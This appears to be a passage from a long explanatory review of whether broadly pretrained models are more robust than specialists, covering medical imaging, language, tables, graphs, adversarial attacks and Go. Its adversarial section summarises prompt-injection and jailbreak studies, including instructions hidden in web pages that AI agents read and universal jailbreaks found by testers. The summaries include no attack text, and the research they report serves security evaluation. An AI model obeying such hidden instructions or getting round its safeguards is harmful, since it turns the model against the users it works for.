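Weight averaging helps here too. Averaging each Qwen3-8B specialist's weights equally with those of the untuned model raised the specialist's average score on other public tasks by 6.9 points and lowered its score on its own task by 0.2. The trade-off was worse for the smallest models. On the company's internal tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 9.6 points on its own task and gained only 2.0 on the others.

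### The right task with unfamiliar inputs

Routing can't fix the second kind of failure, because the request has already reached the right specialist. The customer-support study trained its question-answering specialists on 200 simulated examples and tested them on questions and answers written by experts. Tuning made Qwen3-8B worse at its own task, lowering its score from 49.0 to 39.6. The drop was smaller with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and gave a score of 45.8. Two hundred examples is very few, and the expert answers also differed from the simulated ones in format and citation style, which affects a score based on matching words.

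*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure with more data. Two Qwen3 models were tuned on 5,000 pairs of examples to detect false statements in AI output. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on the actions of AI agents. The paper suggests this happened because the synthetic training examples differed from the outside tests, particularly in their types of error and the complexity of their contexts.

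Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, measured how this develops during tuning. They trained over 100 models that combine a language model with a neural network pretrained on DNA, RNA or proteins. In the DNA task, the model had to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease through a network of interacting molecules. The test on unfamiliar cases used molecular networks that did not appear in the tuning data.

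For the smallest model, accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass through the tuning data to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar networks it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. In an RNA task, where the model chose drug targets for a disease it had not trained on, accuracy fell by about 18 points from its peak. Unlike the image models that Andreassen and colleagues followed, these models became less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A developer testing only on familiar inputs would have kept tuning well past the point where accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked.

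Repeating the same examples did more harm than adding new ones. In a protein task, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000, while training on each example only once, improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar species, though the gains soon levelled off.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers instead of training it to copy worked answers, also helped. On the DNA task, the smallest model scored about 71% on unfamiliar networks after eight passes of copying alone, and about 78% when one to three of the eight passes were copying and the rest were reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per pass, so the comparison somewhat favours the mixed schedule, but reinforcement learning alone did worse than the mixture.

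## How do general and specialist models compare head to head in medicine, language and other fields?

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor at a time, such as the pretraining data or the tuning method, but a hospital choosing software has to compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. To show which of two models is less brittle, a comparison must give both the same task and information, change the inputs in a way that is new to both, and use test cases that were not chosen based on either model's errors. The older ImageNet tests don't meet all of these conditions, because web-trained models had already seen many sketches and ImageNet-A contains only images that one model misclassified.

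Comparisons also often give one side more information than the other. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to find out whether language models can replace specialised models on data such as tables, graphs and proteins. In one comparison, a language model beat older methods at filling gaps in a database of facts, but only the language model received written descriptions of the entries. Of the twelve comparisons the review relied on most, four gave one side information that the other lacked, and only four reported or controlled the computing budget.

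### Polyps, blood vessels and breast tumours

*Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2025) compared Google's Gemini with specialist models at segmentation, or marking the pixels that belong to an object. The three tasks were to find polyps in images from inside the bowel, blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and tumours in breast ultrasound. Each specialist was a network trained for that one task. The researchers gave Gemini's image generator, Nano Banana, no task-specific training, only the picture and one sentence asking for a black-and-white mask of the object.

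They scored the masks by Dice overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels the model marked, B is the set an expert marked, and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. If each marked 1,000 pixels and 600 pixels are in both sets, the score is 1,200 / 2,000, or 60%. A perfect mask scores 100%, and one that misses the object scores 0%.

The team ran each specialist on its whole test set and kept the 5% of images on which it scored highest and the 5% on which it scored lowest. They then gave both groups to Gemini.

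| Task | Images | Specialist | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Easiest 5% | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Polyps | Hardest 5% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Breast tumours | Easiest 5% | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| Breast tumours | Hardest 5% | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| Retinal vessels | Easiest 5% | 91.5% | 62.4% |
| Retinal vessels | Hardest 5% | 58.7% | 28.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini was more robust on the hard polyp and tumour images, and suggest that its broad training gave it a general sense of what an object looks like. Their conclusion is hard to accept because, as with CounterAnimal, the images were selected based on one model's errors. Suppose two equally good models each segment 90% of images perfectly and fail completely on the other 10%, and their failures are unrelated. On the images that the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second averages 90%. Selecting images that the second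 model got wrong would reverse the result.

The easy images have the opposite bias because they are the ones the specialist did best on. A fairer test would have ranked the images by something independent of both models, such as polyp size or how much doctors disagreed about the polyp's outline.

Gemini also did badly on the hard images. Its Dice score was 23.6%, which means that less than a quarter of what it marked was polyp, assuming its mask and the correct one were the same size. Its outlines were also far from the correct ones. On the hard polyps, 95% of outline points were within 305 pixels of the other outline for Gemini and 332 for the specialist, compared with 7 for the specialist on the easy polyps. Even if a clinic could identify all the hard polyp images in advance and use Gemini for them, the average score over the whole test set would rise by only about one point.

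It isn't clear that the hard images were unfamiliar, either. For vessels and tumours, the researchers trained and tested the specialists on images from the same collections. A low score may simply mean that the object was small or faint, or that the expert's outline was questionable.

The retinal result is more convincing because the choice of images favoured Gemini and it still lost by 30 points. Part of the gap arises because small errors lower the Dice score sharply when the object is thin. If a mask is shifted sideways by one pixel, a vessel three pixels wide scores 67%, while a square object 100 pixels wide scores 99%. Gemini found the main vessels but drew them imprecisely. It also marked some fine vessels that were missing from the expert's mask but became visible when the researchers increased the contrast, so its true accuracy may be a little higher than its score.

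Nano Banana is a 2025 model, and the team did not try to improve the instructions, so newer general models may do considerably better. But the bias from selecting hard cases would remain.

### The same network with and without pretraining

A cleaner way to test pretraining is to train the same network twice, once from a pretrained start and once from scratch, and choose the shifted test sets in advance. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) did this for three-dimensional medical scans in *nnFoundation*. They pretrained two networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources, hiding 75 to 80% of each scan and training the networks to fill in the missing parts.

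This pretraining is broad by the standards of radiology, though much narrower than Gemini's. Both versions of each network were then trained on one segmentation task, so the comparison is between two specialists with different starting points.

The team tested them in seven settings. In four, the new scans came from hospitals left out of the training data and showed the heart (in two of the settings), the pancreas or bladder tumours. In two others, the new scans came from a different collection of heart or spine scans. In the last, networks trained to outline brain tumours were tested on scans from Africa. The table gives average Dice scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average share of its score on familiar scans that each network kept on the new ones. It also includes nnU-Net, a popular program that designs and trains a new network for each dataset, and Merlin, the best of seven earlier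 foundation models in these tests.

| Network | Familiar scans | Shifted scans | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pretrained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 88.2% |
| Convolutional, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 88.5% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.655 | 0.512 | 78.2% |
| nnU-Net, from scratch | 0.827 | 0.700 | 84.7% |
| Merlin | 0.829 | 0.705 | 85.1% |

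Pretraining raised the convolutional network's shifted score by 0.045. Comparing the two versions within each task gives a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.074 for this gain, which is clearly above zero. The versions' separate intervals, 0.665 to 0.809 with pretraining and 0.621 to 0.770 without, overlap a great deal, but they are wide mostly because some tasks are much harder than others, and the within-task comparison removes that variation. The score rose only from 0.783 to 0.793 on the pancreas, but from 0.660 to 0.772 on spines with metastases.

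It is not so clear that the pretrained network is less brittle, meaning that its score drops less when the scans change. It was also 0.025 better on familiar scans, which accounts for about half of its advantage on shifted ones. It kept a larger share of its score on shifted scans, by 2.8 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 5.6. The comparison also covers only seven settings, two of which used the same heart scans for training. The pretrained network is still the better choice for a hospital because it is more accurate on both kinds of scan.

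### Why the transformer gained more

The transformer gained 0.215 on shifted scans, nearly five times as much as the convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole scan, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring points belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both are largely true of medical scans, so the network needs fewer examples to learn a task. A transformer divides the scan into blocks and has to learn from data how the blocks relate to one another. A few hundred labelled scans may not be enough for this, but the transformer can learn most of these relationships from two million unlabelled ones.

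The difference in size, as well as design, could explain the result. The transformer had 674 million parameters and the convolutional network 102 million, and larger networks are usually harder to train on little data. The transformer trained from scratch also did badly on familiar scans, so much of the gain from pretraining came from learning the tasks at all. On bladder tumours, the averages imply that the transformer trained from scratch scored about 0.02 on shifted scans, close to complete failure. Excluding that result, the pretrained transformer still scored much higher, at 0.777 compared with 0.593.

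Short training probably exaggerated both gains. For the seven shifted settings, Harsy and colleagues trained every network for 150 epochs instead of the usual 1,000, to limit overfitting to the familiar scans. Networks that start from scratch often need longer. On one PET task outside these seven settings, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 150 raised the convolutional network's score from 0.080 to 0.336 when it started from scratch, and from 0.348 to 0.412 when it was pretrained. On a set of abdominal organs, the from-scratch version scored 0.842 and the pretrained version 0.848 after 150 epochs, and both scored 0.855 after 1,000. These are scores on familiar scans, but they suggest that the shifted comparison would also have been closer with full training.

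More labelled data narrows the gap as well. Outside partners trained the convolutional network on their own scans, both from the pretrained weights and from scratch. With a tenth of their labelled data, pretraining raised the average Dice score by 0.042. With half of it, the gain was 0.009, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and with all of it, the gain was 0.011. These tests also used familiar scans. The results imply that pretraining helps most when developers can't label many examples.

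### Earlier medical foundation models

Pretraining on medical scans did not guarantee an advantage. On scans that differed from the training data, Merlin was the only one of the seven earlier foundation models to score higher than nnU-Net trained from scratch, by 0.005. The other six scored between 0.549 and 0.682. On 34 ordinary segmentation datasets, none of the seven beat nnU-Net, although several had been reported as competitive on narrower tests.

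The types of scan used in pretraining explain some of this. Six of the seven models were pretrained only on CT scans, while five of the shifted settings used only MRI. The seventh, Curia, was pretrained on both, and it scored slightly higher than either of the new networks on the two shifted heart MRI tests. But scan type is evidently not the only factor. Curia processes scans one slice at a time and did poorly elsewhere, while Merlin had the best average of the seven despite being pretrained on only 15,000 CT scans.

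The same concern about coverage applies to the new networks. The team removed 88,477 exact copies of test scans from the pretraining data, but the remaining 2.1 million scans probably still include many from similar scanners and patients. If so, the shift was less new to the pretrained networks than to those trained from scratch. The study did not test whether the gains came from the amount, variety or curation of the data. On classification tasks, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, the pretrained convolutional network was less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

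### From text classifiers to reworded medical questions

Early comparisons in language used models much smaller than today's. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested models such as BERT on seven datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example by coming from a new source. BERT and similar models lost much less accuracy than older models, including ones that only count words. As with the first CLIP results, the older models differed in design as well as in pretraining, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Larger pretrained models were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining data seemed to help.

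In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that many earlier tests used distribution shifts that were too easy, and introduced BOSS, a benchmark covering five tasks and 20 datasets. When training data was plentiful, smaller models tuned for the task clearly beat large language models on text similar to that data. On text that differed from it, large language models given a few examples in the prompt did better. This comparison is closer to the choice developers face now, but the large models may have seen similar text, or even the test sets, in pretraining.

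*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tests a different change, in which a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. The study used 200 multiple-choice medical questions, half from DiagnosisQA and half from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. A language model wrote ten new versions of each question. Some replaced clinical terms with everyday ones, and others expanded abbreviations or reordered sentences. Three smaller models checked whether each version and the original implied each other, and two language models and a clinician then reviewed the versions that passed. This left 1,761 rewordings.

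The researchers gave the original and reworded questions to 16 open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, some general and some with additional medical training. The main measure is the share of rewordings on which a model changes its answer. A model that answers B to the original question and gives a different answer to one of nine rewordings scores 11% on that question. Averages ranged from 7% to 17% for the general models and from 9% to 17% for the medical ones.

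This design avoids the main flaw of the segmentation study, because the choice of questions did not depend on either side's errors. It also allows comparisons between general and medical models of the same family and size. The table shows how the medical version differed from the general one, in percentage points. A positive number in the last two columns means the medical version changed its answer more often.

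| General model | Accuracy, MedQA | Changed answers, MedQA | Changed answers, DiagnosisQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +1 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +3 | +5.2 | −1.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −15 | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +16 | +3.9 | −1.0 |

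Medical training had no consistent effect on stability. Only one of the 14 differences was statistically significant, a 5.2-point increase for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The team did not correct for the number of tests. If medical training had no effect and the 14 tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one significant result. On MedQA, six of the seven medical versions were less stable, which might mean that medical training slightly reduces stability, but on DiagnosisQA four of the seven were more stable.

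Stability also varied independently of accuracy. The medical version of Qwen3 was 16 points more accurate on MedQA than the general one, but at least one rewording changed whether the model's answer was right for 37% of the questions, the highest figure in the study. The smallest general Qwen2.5 model had the lowest figure, 15%, but got only 29% of the original questions right. A model that gets a question wrong however it is phrased counts as stable, so a model can score well on this measure, as on effective robustness, because it is bad at the task.

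The medical models had started as general ones, so the comparison shows what additional specialisation does to a broadly pretrained model, but not how a model trained only on medical text would do. The models were also small, and the researchers made them choose an answer without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may be steadier, with or without medical training.

### Tables, graphs, time series and proteins

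For data other than images and text, Rezaee concludes that language models have not matched the robustness of specialised models. The only reasons given in the review's summary are that language models are fragile on spatial tasks and that foundation models for time series are fragile in unfamiliar domains. Many of those time series models contain no language model, so the second reason is weak evidence about whether language models can replace specialists. The underlying studies deserve more weight than Rezaee's conclusion, and their findings differ by type of data.

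The most relevant comparison is on tables. According to Rezaee, language models that read a table row as text do well when there are only a handful of labelled examples. With more examples, gradient-boosted trees, a standard specialist method that combines many simple decision rules, overtake them while using much less computation. Foundation models designed for tables, such as TabPFN, compete better with the trees. They are pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables and no language.

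The review cites evaluations on 142 datasets, including some where the test rows come from a later period than the training rows and others where they come from groups absent from training, such as new customers. The foundation models did best on small and medium-sized tables without such shifts, and their advantage shrank considerably under either kind of shift. Elsewhere, trees and other specialised methods did as well or better. The general models' lead was therefore largest on familiar inputs, whereas broad pretraining would ideally help most on unfamiliar ones.

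Graphs show how a specialist can be completely immune to one particular change. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Listing the points in a different order does not change the graph. A graph neural network updates its description of each point by a rule of this kind:

new(v) = f( old(v), Σ g(old(u)) )

Here v is a point, the sum runs over the points u linked to it, and f and g are functions the network learns. A sum is the same in any order, so renumbering the points cannot affect the result. This holds for every ordering and requires no training.

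A language model has to read the graph as a list, in which order matters. In one experiment that Rezaee describes, researchers changed only how they wrote the graph down, and accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Feeding the graph through a separate trained encoder raised accuracy by as much as 73 points over text alone, but this reintroduces a specialised component. The graph network's guarantee covers only the order of the points, so it doesn't help when a network trained on one family of molecules has to predict the behaviour of another.

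For time series, such as electricity demand or sales, most of the evidence is about whether pretraining on text helps at all. Rezaee reports that Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. On 13 datasets, the reduced systems usually did as well as the originals or better, and needed far less computing. Shuffling the input barely changed the original systems' predictions, although the order of events should be essential to a forecast.

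Other forecasting models that pretrain on many time series do well on new series without further training. For time series, breadth seems to help when the pretraining data is of the same type as the task. But the review also cites studies that found test data had leaked into the training of such models, so they may have already seen some of the series they were tested on.

There is too little evidence on proteins to say whether general or specialist models perform better. Models that learn from amino-acid sequences have proved useful, but at least two research groups needed to add information about the protein's three-dimensional shape. The review reports no test comparing general and specialised models on proteins unlike those in their training data. In chemistry, a model pretrained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text beat specialised graph networks on several tasks, although smaller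 models of the same kind had trouble with rings and branches.

Many of these results also come from studies with incomplete reporting. Rezaee graded 43 of the main studies and found that 88% did not address whether test data had leaked into training. In 40% of cases, only a system's own developers had evaluated it. Rezaee was the review's only author and did the grading alone.

The table below gives the result for each field and how much confidence it deserves.

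| Field | Shift | Which did better | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps and breast tumours | Images hardest for the specialist | Gemini, though both failed | Low: the specialist's errors decided which images to use |
| Retinal vessels | Images hardest for the specialist | Specialist | Fairly high for this 2025 version of Gemini |
| 3D scans, convolutional network | New hospitals, regions and collections | Pretrained version, by 0.045 | Fairly high for the direction, lower for the size |
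| 3D scans, transformer | The same | Pretrained version, by 0.215 | High for the direction, lower for the size |
| 3D scans, earlier foundation models | The same | Usually nnU-Net trained from scratch | Moderate: most had pretrained only on CT |
| Text classification and similar tasks | New sources of text | Large language models given examples | Moderate: possible overlap with pretraining data |
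| Medical questions | Rewording | Neither | Moderate, and only for small models |
| Tables | Later periods and new groups | Specialised methods, or a tie | Moderate to low |
| Graphs | Points listed in a different order | Graph neural networks | High: their design guarantees it |
| Time series | Unfamiliar domains | Unclear | Low |
| Proteins | No direct comparison | Unknown | None |

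## Are broadly pretrained models harder to exploit on purpose?

Most of the tests so far measured a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody chose to make it fail. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs only one input that works, and can often reuse it. Against such an attacker, worst-case robustness (accuracy on the inputs that are worst for the model) matters more than average-case robustness (accuracy over the inputs it ordinarily receives).

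A short lemma shows how far apart the two can be. As Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI*, it holds for any system that fails on at least one possible input. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that the system normally receives, and let δ be the distribution that always produces the failing input. Replacing a share η of the normal inputs with that one gives

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + ηδ

The system now fails at least a share η of the time, however rarely it failed before, because the bad input alone makes up that share. The new distribution is also within η of the old one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs. For any set S,

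|μ(S) − μ′(S)| = η · |μ(S) − δ(S)| ≤ η

since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Suppose a general model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs and a narrow specialist fails on 1 in 100. An attacker knows one failing input for each model and uses it for 5% of the inputs that model receives. The general model then fails 5.01% of the time and the specialist 5.95%, so the general model's hundredfold advantage almost disappears.

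The lemma assumes nothing about how a system was built, so it holds for both general and narrow systems. But it does assume that the attacker has found a failing input and can deliver it, and systems may differ greatly in how hard that is. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score a system can get under any distribution of those tasks is its score on the worst one. Adding tasks to the list can lower that minimum but never raise it. A system that accepts more kinds of input therefore gives an attacker more to choose from, though this doesn't show which of two systems is easier to exploit on a task they share.

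### Random and preset changes to images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after someone alters them. On average, the rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size.

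The larger models usually had more training data too, so some of the apparent benefit of data came from size. A joint fit separates the two:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion lowers the rate by only 2 points if the model's size stays the same. But the number of images is a rough measure of breadth, and the choice of images seems to have mattered. The largest version of DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. The SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data and only came close to that rate.

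Most of the "attacks" in this study did not involve searching for a change that would fool a particular model. They included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks with preset patterns, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R. The study leaves model-specific searches to future work, so its results are mostly further evidence about average-case robustness. Web-trained models had also already seen many corrupted images and drawings.

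One experiment came closer to testing models against an attacker. Researchers fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on masked images, and the classifiers learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours, which an attacker could easily switch to.

### Small optimised changes

DINOv2's advantage disappears when a computer searches for the most damaging change. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) tested the smallest DINOv2 model on photographs of everyday objects. Changing each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255 cut its accuracy from 94.9% to zero. The paper also tested three sizes of DINOv2 at finding pictures of the same building, and their scores fell from between 84 and 89 out of 100 to below 1.6. The largest of the three had nearly the lowest attack success rate in the 36-model study, so resisting random and preset changes evidently doesn't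 protect a model against optimised ones. But the simulated attacker had full access to the model's weights, which real attackers often lack.

CLIP is just as easy to fool. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked its image network by changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255, and its text network by changing one character in a news item that CLIP had to sort by topic. The table also shows the same models after adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data.

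| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | News topics | News topics, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L/14, adversarially trained | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |
| ViT-H/14, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 46.3% | 72.3% | 53.3% |
| ViT-g/14, adversarially trained | 72.0% | 41.3% | 66.7% | 46.3% |

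The two larger models did no better than the smallest on attacked images and slightly worse on attacked text. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers also fall to about zero accuracy under attacks like these, so the test can't show which kind of model is easier to exploit. It does show that CLIP's large gains under natural shift don't carry over to deliberate attack.

Adversarial training recovered part of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The largest model had the largest drop, possibly because the team trained it in smaller batches. Even after this training, the attack fooled the ViT-L/14 on more than a third of the images the model would otherwise have classified correctly. Adversarially training either the image network or the text network alone left the other as vulnerable as before.

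By contrast, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *The Many Faces of Robustness* was about 17 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard one. Broad pretraining may therefore reduce how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. But the two experiments used different test classes and may have used attacks of different strength, so this comparison is only suggestive.

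Belousov and colleagues tried a defence that requires no retraining. They reduced each picture to three levels per colour channel and blurred it slightly before giving it to the model. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 94.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 0.4% to 79.6%. It was still 77.3% when the attacker took the defence into account, though a better attack might lower that figure.

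Size had given no protection by itself, but larger models benefited more from this kind of defence. Under the strongest attack, with the colour reduction alone, the smallest DINOv2 model scored 72.0 for finding buildings, the middle one 82.8 and the largest 88.9.

### Size and computing power in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found something similar for text. They tested two families of pretrained language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They tuned most of them as classifiers for one task each, such as spotting spam or telling whether a film review is positive. They attacked the models with automated methods that add text to an input, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

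Without any defensive training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on only some tasks.

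Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power. They also better resisted an attack slightly different from the one used in training, although no model reliably resisted a very different one.

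The team then asked who benefits when both sides spend more. For each model size, they plotted the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against the computing power spent on adversarial training, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If the line has slope s, then

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who doubles spending raises the attacker's costs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles spending more than offsets the increase. But the lines for larger models lay further in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it. No model in the study reached that point, and the experiments covered only one kind of defence.

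Every model in this study had broad pretraining, so its results are about size, not breadth. Evidence on size from 2026 is also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports on reward models, which score other models' answers during training, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as model size increased.

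*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, found that language models with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong answers in their prompts, as its theory predicted. It gave 21 models a few worked examples, some with wrong answers, and measured what share of wrong answers each model could tolerate. However, a Cerebras model with 590 million parameters tolerated 30%, while one with 1.3 billion tolerated only 20%. Models that did poorly with correct examples tolerated almost no wrong ones, so part of the trend reflects whether a model could do the task at all. Swapping a set share of the answers is also a far more limited attack than searching all possible inputs.

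### Measurements on recent models

The broadest recent survey is *aiXamine*, in which Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 language models. One test used questions that earlier researchers had reworded to mislead language models, and another used text in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English. The 20 models with the best overall results all did worse on the misleading questions, scoring between 61.6 and 77.2 out of 100, compared with between 82.4 and 91.6 on the unusual styles.

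Across all the models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.75. Taori and colleagues found almost no such link between adversarial and effective robustness in image classifiers. The difference probably comes from what the tests measure. Every model gets the same misleading questions, none of them tailored to it. A more capable language model is also likely to do better on both tests, and effective robustness is designed to remove that effect.

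The survey also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. On average, a model scored 47 points higher on the category of jailbreak it resisted best than on the one it resisted worst. An attacker can choose the worst category, so a high average score overstates the model's protection.

Training after pretraining can matter more than size. Qwen3.5 models' overall scores for safety, security and privacy rose from 59.0 to 73.4 between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 3 more points up to 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues also compared models that share a base but differ in distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's outputs. One kind of distillation cut the score on misleading questions from 56.9 to 2.6. The researchers attribute this drop to the smaller model copying its teacher too exactly, which they say made it very sensitive to small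 changes. But guessing would score at least a third on questions with two or three possible answers. A score of 2.6 therefore suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the drop may not be purely a loss of robustness.

Attacks by people are a more realistic test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper led by the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. The attackers hid instructions in web pages and other material that the models would read while working as agents. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness.

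Even the lowest of these rates is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 8 tries at the highest rate and 139 at the lowest. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, but a difference this large still means an attack takes more time and resources.

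*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of attack, also found no consistent advantage for larger models. The larger Llama and Gemma models had lower attack success rates than the smaller ones (22.0% versus 29.9% for Llama, and 13.8% versus 18.7% for Gemma). The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 10.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 25.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model was also newer. Attack success also depended on the software around the model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models in different agent software, only 22% still worked, so a low rate in one product may not hold in another.

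Another measure is how long experts need to find a jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' safeguards and works with developers to improve them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, but finding them took longer as safeguards improved. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. For requests related to biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

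Pretraining is unlikely to explain a change that large in six months. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, credits the improvement mainly to effort and investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. There was much less progress against attackers who can change a model's weights, because they can remove the safeguards altogether.

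### Superhuman specialists in Go

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether narrow specialists are any harder to exploit, because they do one task with fixed rules and do it far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, and won 97% of its games against it. A Go expert on the research team then learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that even amateurs easily beat the trained opponents.

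Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding positions from the original attack to the program's training. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker, but a new one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The second defence alternated between training the program and training its attacker, for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games against deep search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% against shallower search. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but similar attacks beat that too.

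The first two defences gave some protection, since attackers' win rates against deep search were well below the original 97%. But Go should be easy to defend, because players have a limited number of legal moves and defending against attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary play. Most of the successful attacks were also variations on one strategy that a human novice can quickly learn to counter. If a specialist is still exploitable under these conditions, being narrow and highly skilled is not enough to prevent exploitation.

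Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself and so rarely meets an unusual style. If so, training against more varied opponents might help, and a specialist could do that without becoming a general model. The team did not test a Go program with broad pretraining, so these results don't show whether one would be harder to beat.

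## What do general models do when a question lies outside their knowledge?

A classifier with a fixed list of answers has to choose one of them, whatever the input. It gives each class a score z and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "something else". Suppose a classifier with classes only for cats and dogs is given a chest X-ray and scores it 3 for cat and 0 for dog. It will label the X-ray "cat" with 95% confidence. ImageNet-O, the test that has pictures of a Tyrannosaurus but no class for it, consists of images that cause failures like this.

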